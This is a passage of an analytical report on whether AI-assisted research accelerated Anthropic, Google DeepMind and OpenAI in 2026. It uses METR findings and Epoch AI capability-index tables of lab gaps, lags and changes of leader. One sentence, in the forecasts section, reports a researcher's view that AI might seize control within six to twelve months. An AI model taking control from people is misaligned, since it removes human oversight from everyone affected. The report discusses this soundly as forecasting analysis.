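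Google DeepMind's evidence resembles METR's. Its models' scores on an internal capability index had risen steadily since late 2024. The new Argon model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

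A single score above the trend could also be the start of an acceleration. A lab that moved from 15 to 29 points a year would be only about five points above its old trend after four months, perhaps one model release later. Google DeepMind attributed its extra points to compute and investment, while METR ruled out faster growth in compute and attributed most of Anthropic's extra points to AI. Both may be right about the lab they studied. But the two studies started from different assumptions, and a lab that attributes every high score to something other than AI will be slow to notice that AI is speeding it up.

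A finding of "no significant acceleration" does not rule out a modest one. METR's interval for Anthropic extends 0.4 below the estimate, even though it uses a year of scores from after the change. If Google DeepMind's data are about as noisy, the lab could have sped up by 30% without being able to detect it.

In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Kavukcuoglu became the lab's chief after Hassabis stepped down.

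The two accounts can both be true, because AI can be a major factor in progress without raising its pace. As ideas get harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort just to keep progressing at the same rate, and Google DeepMind might have slowed down without AI. Kavukcuoglu also spoke weeks after the October report and may have had newer models in mind. He may also have used "recursive self-improvement" loosely, to mean the kind of partial automation described in the report's second finding. A finding in a safety report has to be specific and defensible, and a finding of acceleration would raise awkward questions about safeguards. Kavukcuoglu, by contrast, was speaking for a lab that had recently been trying to catch up, and had good reason to make its progress sound fast. The interview included no numbers, so it is weaker evidence than the index, but it is a reason not to treat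 the October finding as settled for the rest of the year.

### OpenAI's account of itself

OpenAI's statements fall between the two. OpenAI wrote in its September report that many of its staff had the impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". It also warned that the overall pace of research would probably not keep up with its figures for code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

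The same report announced that OpenAI had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The claim describes what agents can do at their best. A month later, by OpenAI's estimate, agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help.

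In its November report, OpenAI included its own version of the ECI among its measures of research output, so a calculation like the one METR did for Anthropic is possible for OpenAI too. No outside group appears to have examined OpenAI's pace with comparable access.

### What the estimate implies about researchers

If AI nearly doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have helped researchers by more than that. Cotra reasons that capability grows through training compute and better methods, and since training compute didn't start growing faster, better methods had to supply the entire increase. To double the total, methods would have to advance three times as fast if they had supplied half of the earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they had supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

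Better methods need both labour and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, which is standard in economics. Output is then the square root of the product of labour and chips. With the chips unchanged, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, so making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the amount of labour needed further. Cotra settles on about ten times as much, which she compares to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

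Anthropic's staff informally reported about a 12-fold uplift from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the result of Cotra's own formula. The median in the March survey had been fourfold. If the staff overstated their speed by half, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the uplift would be eightfold, still within the formula's range. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures are uncertain. If AI's true acceleration of progress were only 1.3-fold, much less labour would be enough to produce it, and the staff's estimates would look badly inflated.

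Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the result also rules out the strictest views of how far a shortage of chips holds research back. If labour and chips could replace each other as little as coding and human review do in the estimate by Demirer and colleagues, even unlimited labour would speed up progress on methods by at most 26%, and AI could not have doubled Anthropic's pace. This argument depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the speed-up. To those who doubt that AI was responsible, Davidson replies that progress did speed up, so if extra labour didn't cause it, AI progress must have become easier.

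The report persuaded Davidson that AI will fully automate research sooner than expected, but it was weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Davidson still thinks a shortage of chips could slow progress later. Whether progress keeps accelerating matters more for the gaps between labs, since rivals can repeat a one-time doubling after a delay.

### The November forecasts

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts more than Davidson did. In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. They calculated that a speed-up of 1.7 due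 to AI is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

They estimated these dates in several ways. Extrapolating the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028, and extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027. They also ran their full model and kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. Half of those reach a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. Requiring the simulations to also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May makes the forecast later.

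The February date deserves the least weight. Very few of the simulations had predicted such a speed-up, so the forecast is based on a small and unusual group of them. If the model was wrong about 2026 because its structure is wrong, selecting the runs that happened to match won't fix it. The other methods are more robust, though they also use Anthropic's figures.

Others also shortened their forecasts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) cited METR's estimate and predicted that AI as good as the best human AI researchers would arrive within a couple of years at most, and possibly within months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects such revisions. The most alarming is from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI alignment research, who thought AI might seize control within six to twelve months. These forecasts show how seriously informed people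 took the report. They are not separate evidence that Anthropic sped up, because METR's estimate was one of the reasons for them, and the most important one for Lifland and colleagues.

Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that other people found METR's report surprising. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put it at 1.5 or more about six weeks before the report. Mowshowitz argues that the labs had been telling everyone what their private data showed. That is partly fair, but only Anthropic had vouched for its figure until then, and METR's main contribution was to have outsiders examine the claim. Mowshowitz also emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Lorica reports that this finding covers only one year, and nobody else can check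 it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the forecasts on different grounds, using data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks their agents can finish in real work. If capability scores translated directly into task length, agents with an 80% success rate should handle tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI observed, and 41 times as long as Google did. The task length OpenAI observed also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts of this kind predict. Naam's comparison doesn't affect the 1.9 figure, because a lab can double its pace on benchmarks whatever the scores mean in practice. But it weakens the next step in the argument, that rising scores lead to AI that can do a researcher's job.

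### One lab faster, another steady

The assessments of Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ in almost every respect, which weakens the support that the contrast between the labs appears to give to lead amplification. By mid-2026, Anthropic was among the leaders and had sped up, while Google DeepMind was struggling to keep up and had not sped up.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | METR, with access to internal data | The company itself |
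| Index | Anthropic's version of the ECI | Google DeepMind's own index |
| Comparison | Since October 2025, against March 2024 to October 2025 | Trend since late 2024 |
| Finding | About twice the earlier pace | No significant acceleration |
| Explanation | AI, for perhaps 80% of the current increase | More compute and investment, for Argon's high score |
| People's role | No highly significant autonomous contributions by AI to the most important parts of training | People steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes |

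The difference in periods may matter most. A pace multiplier measures the change in a lab's pace, so a lab with a steady pace isn't necessarily slow. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities in general began improving faster with the arrival of reasoning models. If Google DeepMind benefited from them in late 2024, its steady pace since then would already include that speedup. Anthropic could have doubled its pace a year later and still be moving no faster than Google DeepMind.

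nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread on LessWrong, makes this case for Anthropic and OpenAI after reading METR's report. On the ordinary ECI, the best available score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Broken down by lab, that acceleration was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show nothing similar at the time. Anthropic's own slope doubled in late 2025, which is visible even without internal models. Each lab therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, roughly a year apart. Nobody credits coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because in 2024 they weren't good enough. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause, when it could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving late.

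METR's figures are partly compatible with the late-arrival theory. Its estimate of 1.4 for all developers together is what one would expect if some of them had sped up earlier, and METR accepts that causes other than AI played a part in late 2025. But Anthropic was already using reinforcement learning by February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that reasoned at length, so the delay would have to be in how far it scaled up the training. The theory also has to explain why the pace stayed high through the autumn of 2026, by which time AI was doing far more of Anthropic's work. It is plausible that reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI-assisted research sustained it. METR's account is close to that, although public data can't establish how much each contributed.

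In either case, the order of events fits poorly with lead amplification, which predicts that the leader's overall lead will grow. OpenAI had the most capable models for much of the period before October 2025. nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's pace before its acceleration was slightly faster than OpenAI's before its own, and that the same was true afterwards, which let Anthropic catch up and then pass OpenAI.

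A narrower version of this explanation could still be true, in which a lead in coding agents, rather than in general capability, speeds up research. Anthropic relied on agents earlier and more heavily than OpenAI did, so it could have been behind on the ECI and still had better tools for its own research. This would also explain why Google DeepMind, whose agents did little of its work alone, did not speed up. But almost any lab that speeds up will have been ahead in something, so testing this version requires naming the relevant skill in advance and checking whether the lab that leads in it speeds up next.

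The broader contrast is easier to check. If Google DeepMind had really gained only 15 points a year on a scale where Anthropic gained 29, Anthropic would have gained 14 points on it between October 2025 and October 2026. That is more than twice the error in measuring how a gap changes, so it should be clear on any index that scores both labs' models.

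## Gaps among the leading labs

Epoch AI's index scores the public models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, so it can show whether one lab pulled away from the others. On this index, the leader's average margin over the second and third labs was about the same in 2026 as in 2024. The labs often changed places, though. Google DeepMind fell from first in November 2025 to last of the five, for one day, in August 2026.

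### Why the version of the index matters

Epoch AI fits the scores of all models and all benchmarks together, and refits them as new results come in. A model's score can therefore change even if nobody has tested it again. To set the scale, Epoch AI fixes only two scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 130 and GPT-5's at 150.

Refitting can reverse the order of two models. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026, their scores were 153.1 and 153.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points in the data from about June 2026 but trailed it by 0.8 points in September. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 in September and 160 in a later version described in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8*. Comparing scores from different versions can therefore introduce an error of about two points, which is as large as many of the leads between models.

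The scores below all come from the version of the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, which covers models released up to 13 August. Each figure is the score of the best model a company had released by that date.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | 126.2 | 121.1 | 116.9 | No score | 113.6 |
| 1 July 2024 | 128.8 | 130.0 | 127.2 | No score | 122.6 |
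| 1 January 2025 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 135.2 | 130.8 | 129.0 |
| 1 July 2025 | 147.5 | 143.0 | 145.8 | 141.0 | 133.0 |
| 1 January 2026 | 155.1 | 150.0 | 153.1 | 146.9 | 133.0 |
| 1 July 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | 154.6 | 152.1 | 152.6 |
| 13 August 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | 157.1 | 156.2 | 155.2 |

The 90% intervals around the scores of the best 2026 models extend about 2 to 3 points either side. Fable 5's interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and the interval for Google's best model in August runs from 155.2 to 159.6. If the errors are independent, the difference between two such models' scores has an error of about 4 points, and a change in that difference has an error of about 5 points. The intervals were wider in the spring data, mainly because they extended further above the scores.

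The table leaves out Chinese developers, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 would have been just ahead of Google in August. It also leaves out models that labs had not released to the public, such as Claude Mythos Preview. It includes OpenAI's Pro models, which use more computing power on each answer. Without them, OpenAI would have been 3.8 points behind Anthropic on 1 July 2026 instead of 0.8, though a new standard model would have cut that 3.8-point gap to 1.4 eight days later.

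### Gaps and lags since 2024

The next table shows how far the second, third and fifth labs lagged behind the leader. The lag is the number of months since another of the five labs first had a model at least as good as the follower's current best.

| Date | Leader | Gap to second | Gap to third | Gap to fifth | Lag of second | Lag of third | Lag of fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | OpenAI | 5.1 | 9.3 | – | 9.6 | At least 9.6 | – |
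| 1 July 2024 | Anthropic | 1.2 | 2.8 | – | 0.4 | 2.7 | – |
| 1 January 2025 | OpenAI | 7.5 | 8.4 | 13.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 1 July 2025 | OpenAI | 1.7 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 9.6 |
| 1 January 2026 | OpenAI | 2.0 | 5.1 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 4.8 | 15.6 |
| 1 July 2026 | Anthropic | 0.8 | 7.9 | 10.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| 13 August 2026 | Anthropic | 0.8 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 6.2 |

The gap on a single date can depend on which lab has just released a model. On 1 January 2025, OpenAI had released its o1 model only two weeks earlier, and its rivals had not yet responded with new models. Averaging over every day of the year removes most of this noise. The leader was on average 2.6 points ahead of the second lab in 2024, 2.9 in 2025 and 2.6 in 2026 up to 13 August. Its average lead over the third lab was 5.5 points in 2024, 4.8 in 2025 and 5.7 in 2026.

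If AI-assisted research strongly widened the gaps, they should have grown unusually fast in 2026, when labs used agents heavily. In the two-lab model without catch-up, the leader's margin nearly doubled within a year. A similar rise would have taken the gap to third place from 4.8 points to about 9. The gap actually rose by 0.9 points, which is well within the error. This is consistent with a weak effect, or with a stronger one that spillover cancelled.

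The average gap is also what one would expect if all the labs had sped up together. Epoch AI finds that the best available score rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 points a year from September 2024 onwards. A lab 5 points behind would have needed ten months to gain those points at the old pace, but needs only a little over four at the new one. The second lab's lag did fall, from almost ten months at the start of 2024 to between one and four months on most later dates.

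The third lab's lag is harder to reconcile with common acceleration. It grew from about three months in mid-2025 to almost seven in mid-2026, and was still above five in August. By then the five companies had split into two groups, with Anthropic and OpenAI at about 162 and the other three between 155 and 157. The gap between the groups was 4.6 points, slightly more than the error. A year earlier, OpenAI led alone, and xAI, Google and Anthropic followed within three points of one another. The 2026 split is the closest thing in the index to lead amplification, though two labs pulled ahead instead of one.

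OpenAI started 2026 in first place, but three of the four labs behind it improved faster between 1 January and 13 August. OpenAI gained 6.6 points, while Meta gained 22.1, Anthropic 12.5, xAI 9.2 and Google 4.1.

Meta is an extreme case. It released nothing better than Llama 4 for a year after April 2025, and fell 25.5 points and nearly 19 months behind the leader. Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, scored 152.6 and cut the lag to less than five months. Meta must have made much of that progress while its index score was flat, so both lags partly reflect when it chose to release a model. Even so, after falling far behind in its public releases, Meta was able to rejoin the other labs while they were using far better models for their own research.

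### Changes of leader

Under strong lead amplification, first place should change hands less and less often. From January 2024 to mid-August 2026 it changed hands nine times.

| Date | New leader | Model | Points ahead of the previous leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 |
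| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 6.6 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 2.4 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 |

Only o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, took the lead by clearly more than the margin of error, and Gemini 3 Pro came close. The other lead changes could disappear in another version of the data, and new ones could appear. In the June 2026 data, Fable 5 never took the lead. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, which uses a later version, ranks that model first at its release in February 2025, although the September data put it 0.9 points behind o1. The lead probably changed hands about four times a year in 2024 and 2025, and perhaps less often in 2026. OpenAI retook it in early September,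 when GPT-6 Astra entered the ranking in Epoch AI's *Models* at 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's newest model.

Counting changes in the lead also makes the competition look more even than it was. OpenAI had the best public model on about 76% of the days in this period, Anthropic on 20% and Google on 4%. OpenAI led for three long periods of six or seven months each, which are a better test of whether AI-assisted research amplifies a lead than the brief periods are.

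In the first spell, from September 2024 to March 2025, OpenAI's lead fell from 6.6 points to 0.9. In the second, which ended in November 2025, it rose slightly, from 2.4 to 3.4. The third began in December 2025 with a lead of 2.0 points, which grew to 5.8 after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April, just as its researchers were beginning to use agents heavily. That was the largest lead in more than a year. Five weeks later, Opus 4.8 reduced it to 4.0 points, and Fable 5 ended it twelve days after that.

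Individual models have not stayed ahead for longer either. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year from March 2023. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

### What other measures show

User votes suggest that the leading labs' models are converging. On the website Arena, users put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer, and the site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. In its ranking of 26 February 2026, Arena (2026) rated the best models of Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI between 1,503 and 1,481, with margins of error of 8 to 10 points. Under the usual chess formula, that 22-point gap means users prefer the highest-rated of the four models to the lowest-rated 53% of the time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, also concluded that the gap between top models was shrinking.

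The ECI scores from that time match the Arena results. In late February the third lab was 1.6 points behind the first, the smallest gap since September 2024, and the fourth was 4.1 points behind. But by the end of April the gap between first and third place had grown to 7.1 points.

Rankings based on votes can also understate a gap. Several models answer many of the questions people ask chatbots well, so voters choose by tone, length or layout. A vote on one answer is also weak evidence of whether a model can work for a day on a large codebase. Rankings based on votes can differ widely from those based on benchmarks. On 22 November 2026, three of Google's Gemini 4 models held the first three places on Arena, the best of them at 1,539. Anthropic's best model was at 1,514 and Meta's at 1,504, and OpenAI had none in the top fifteen. On difficult questions, Arena had Google, Meta and Anthropic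 within 17 points of one another. Two months earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had held all of the top ten places on the ECI.

Benchmarks can also hide gaps by becoming too easy. Epoch AI describes each benchmark with an S-shaped curve that relates a model's ECI to its expected score. On a hypothetical benchmark with a logistic curve, models with ECIs of 140, 147.5, 155 and 162.5 would score about 50%, 82%, 95% and 99%. The same 7.5-point difference in ECI, roughly the distance between Google and Anthropic in July 2026, changes the score by 32 percentage points in the middle of the curve but by less than 4 near the top. The ECI reduces this problem by giving more weight to benchmarks that still separate the models, but it needs a supply of hard new ones.

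Near the bottom of a logistic curve, ratios of success rates exaggerate differences in ability. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often human judges rate agents' work on real freelance projects as at least as good as a paid professional's. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% of the 240 projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Anthropic's best model therefore succeeded on more than twice as many projects as OpenAI's model, but on a logistic curve the difference in ability is the same as between success rates of 84% and 94%. The comparison also did not include OpenAI's stronger Pro version. The order is more interesting than the ratio, because GPT-5.5 was behind Opus 4.8 here but slightly ahead of it on the ECI.

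METR's time horizon, another common measure, is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held in July 2026, Google's deficit of 7.9 points meant that its best model could complete tasks only a third as long as Anthropic's, while the time horizons of OpenAI and Anthropic differed by about a tenth. In December 2025 Aigazine published horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, but these were predictions from the ECI, so they only restate its gaps in hours. The refitted scores would now put Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 about level.

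In June 2026, the model-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first on its own index, with a score of 64.9. The company later changed the index, so GPT-6 Astra, which came out three months later and did better than Fable 5 on the ECI, is listed with a score of 57. Fable 5's rank also depended on how testers treated its refusals, because Anthropic's safety filters diverted questions to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of tasks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when those substitute answers counted, but dropped significantly when refusals counted as failures. A lead of less than a point on any index is smaller than the effect of such a choice.

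The software around a model can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test released in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar environments that people can solve. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the default setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Two labs' scores on this test could therefore be equal or 37 points apart, depending on whose setup the testers use.

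Arena's February votes therefore suggest that the labs are converging, while freelance projects suggest a wider gap between Anthropic and OpenAI than the ECI does. The spread is largest on tests that involve long pieces of work, which a lab's models would also need to handle to speed up its own research.

### Google's fall and recovery

Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the ECI on 18 November 2025. Google had gained 17.9 points during 2025, more than OpenAI (12.4) or Anthropic (15.7). If a lead in general capability speeds up research, Google should have been well placed to extend its lead.

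Google lost the lead to GPT-5.2 Pro after 23 days. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026 and scored 154.6, 0.4 points below Anthropic's best. Google then released no stronger model for six months. On 1 July it trailed by 7.9 points, up from 2.0 at the start of the year. That 5.9-point increase is slightly larger than the error, so the decline was probably real. Meta passed Google by a small margin on 5 August, and xAI did the same a week later. That month the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote Google off as a contender.

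Part of the decline occurred because Google lacked a new large model good enough to release, and the index compares each lab's best public model whatever its size. Google's next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was still unreleased in July, when the forecasting company FutureSearch was asking what it would score. Meanwhile, the lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash had nearly matched the much larger 3.1 Pro. On 13 August Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 157.1, compared with 155.9 for Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5. Google's small models competed well with its rivals', so it had not lost its ability to do research.

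The slump is also evidence that the pace estimates for the two labs came from scales too different to subtract one from the other. A simple reading of those estimates suggests that Google improved by 15 points a year and Anthropic by 29. At those rates, Anthropic would have gained about 12 points on Google between 1 October 2025 and 13 August 2026. On Epoch AI's index, its lead grew by only 4.3 points, from 1.1 to 5.4. Even on the day before Google's August release, the gain since 1 October was only 6.8 points.

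Google recovered in the autumn with Gemini 4. By 22 November the new models led Arena's text ranking, and the best was 11 points ahead of the second. Google still trailed on work by agents. *DAYJOB*, a test from the data company Surge AI, gives agents tax cases in which they must search a client's records and notice problems the client has missed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, Meta's Muse Wonder 6%, GPT-6 Astra 4.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 3.2%. The exact order is weak evidence, because all these rates are low and Surge AI supplies data to the industry it is testing. But the contrast between chat and long tasks resembles an earlier one.

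In February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were almost equal in general capability. In a later version of the index both score 156. Their strengths were very different, as Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* shows:

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, later version | 156 | 156 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual knowledge) | 74% | 47% |
| Chess puzzles | 51% | 21% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 76% | 79% |
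| MirrorCode (software engineering) | 9% | 33% |

Google's model did better on factual questions and chess puzzles, while Anthropic's did far better on the harder of the two coding tests. Over the next six months, Anthropic's best score rose by 7.5 points and Google's by 2.5. The narrower form of lead amplification, based on coding agents, would predict this, because coding skill helps with debugging a training run and skill at chess puzzles doesn't.

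The case is suggestive but not conclusive, because it involves only two labs and the relevant skill was chosen with hindsight. The delays and departures at Google that year could also have held back its large models, however good its agents were. Google's recovery fits the hypothesis less well. A weakness in agents should have held the company back for longer, unless its researchers were using rivals' tools or better models than the public had. The case does show that a lead in general capability can be lost quickly, since Google held one in November 2025 and had lost it before the end of the year.

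### Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026

By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for first place on the ECI with new models every few weeks. The best score rose from 166 in early September to 173 in a later version of the index. Refitting the index explains about two points of the increase, judging by the change in Opus 4.8's score over the same period. Epoch AI's November 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* found that the two companies' strongest public models were roughly tied on the index.

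Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, compared with 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. No model met the full standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

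Epoch AI's tasks, unlike most benchmark questions, required a finished piece of work, in which an early mistake can spoil the rest. They also reflect one organisation's habits and standards, so another employer might have found a smaller difference. But Anthropic's models also did better than OpenAI's on the freelance projects and the tax cases.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 were again mixed. In November, Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. The standard setup allows a fairer comparison between labs, but Astra's higher score is not merely an artefact, because OpenAI's customers can use software like the adapted setup.

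Anthropic's apparent advantage in long tasks allows a stricter test of whether better agents widen a lead. On the ECI, Anthropic was 5.1 points behind OpenAI at the start of 2026 and 0.8 ahead by July, but it was about 2 points behind again in September and level in November. All the differences since June are within the margin of error, so a small advantage could still be growing undetected. But the rapid gain of the first half of the year did not continue, even though Anthropic's models still seemed to be better at the kind of work that should help research most. If they speed up Anthropic's research more than OpenAI's agents speed up OpenAI's, the difference should show in the models that both labs release in the first half of 2027.

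## Gaps between the leaders and Chinese or open-weight developers

Lead amplification should be easier to see in developers that start well behind than in labs that alternate in first place. In the two-lab model, the gap changes in proportion to its size, so a follower 8 points behind falls further behind four times as fast as one 2 points behind. Chinese developers and open-weight developers, two overlapping groups, have long enough records to check this. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but Meta and Amazon have released open-weight models too. In 2026 these followers were between two and ten months behind the best closed models, depending on the measure, and the measures conflict on whether that lag had grown.

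### Epoch AI's two measurements

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best models by an average of three months since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). The average score gap was 7 ECI points, with an interval of 0 to 14. For January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called a slight widening.

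Epoch AI measured the gap slightly differently in the two years. In 2025 it plotted the best open-weight score and the best overall score over time, and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines over the scores that both had reached. In 2026 it averaged over days instead. The 2025 method leaves out scores that no open-weight model had reached yet, so this change could account for part of the extra half month.

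Both methods use lenient criteria for deciding when a follower has caught up. The 2026 analysis counted an open-weight model as level with an older model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refitted versions of the index. The 2025 analysis counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as matching GPT-4, which scored 126.

The lag in months and the gap in points both grew by a seventh, so the figures don't support the idea that the leaders sped up in 2026. Dividing the gap by the lag gives 2 points a month both times, but that ratio is a poor estimate of the leaders' pace, because the generous test shortens the lag without changing the gap. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain the 8.2 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is about 12 points a year, while the ratio implies 24. The stricter lag of six months fits better. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the best available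 score after September 2024, that score would rise 7 points in six months, close to the observed gap of 8.

Faster progress may still have widened the score gap from late 2024, before agents did much of any lab's work. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by about 6 points a year, so a six-month lag meant a gap of only 3 points. From late 2024 onwards, the same lag would have produced more than twice that gap. The interval of 0 to 14 points around the older average is too wide to confirm this.

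The rise in the lag is well within the margin of error. Even if the 2026 estimate were exact, it would have to exceed 5.3 months, 50% longer than the earlier average, to fall outside the 2025 interval.

The gaps for individual releases vary far more than the average gaps. The table below uses Epoch AI's 2026 data for five open-weight models, each scoring higher than the one before. It compares scores directly, without allowing for error.

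| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | First closed model to score as high | Lag in months | Points behind the best model that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, July version (Alibaba) | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | o3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
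| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | 6.1 |

The lag more than doubled between July and December 2025, when the best closed score rose by 6 points and these open-weight models gained less than one. It then varied between five and eight months with no clear trend. Under lead amplification, the lag should have grown most in 2026, when the leading labs relied on agents most. But none of the changes in this table is certain, because an error of 4 points in the difference between two scores equals more than three months of progress at 14 points a year.

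### Chinese models on benchmarks and in users' votes

In a separate analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag ranged from four months to 14, with the longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. American developers built every model that led the index during those years. When Epoch AI did the analysis, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. On the later scores in the table, Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

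The seven-month lag for Chinese models is about twice the average lag for open-weight models, although many models belong to both groups. One reason is that the analysis of Chinese models used a stricter test for catching up, counting two models as level only if they were within one point of each other. Another is that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, in the summer of 2024. This removed the open-weight lag for a while but did not reduce the Chinese lag.

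Stanford HAI's AI Index, by contrast, concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. It also finds that closed models' lead over open-weight models grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

These percentages come from Arena's ratings, which have no natural zero. The American model led by 39 points, 1,503 to 1,464. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink that lead from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing Arena's predictions about which answer users prefer. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The closed models' 49-point lead corresponds to 57%, up from 51% in August 2024, when the lead was 7 points.

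Converting the ratings to months removes much of the disagreement with Epoch AI. The top American rating on Arena rose from 1,405 points in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, China's 39-point deficit equals about five months of progress, and the 49-point deficit of open-weight models about six and a half. The conversion is rough because ratings shift as new models join, but a small percentage gap on Arena is compatible with a lag of half a year.

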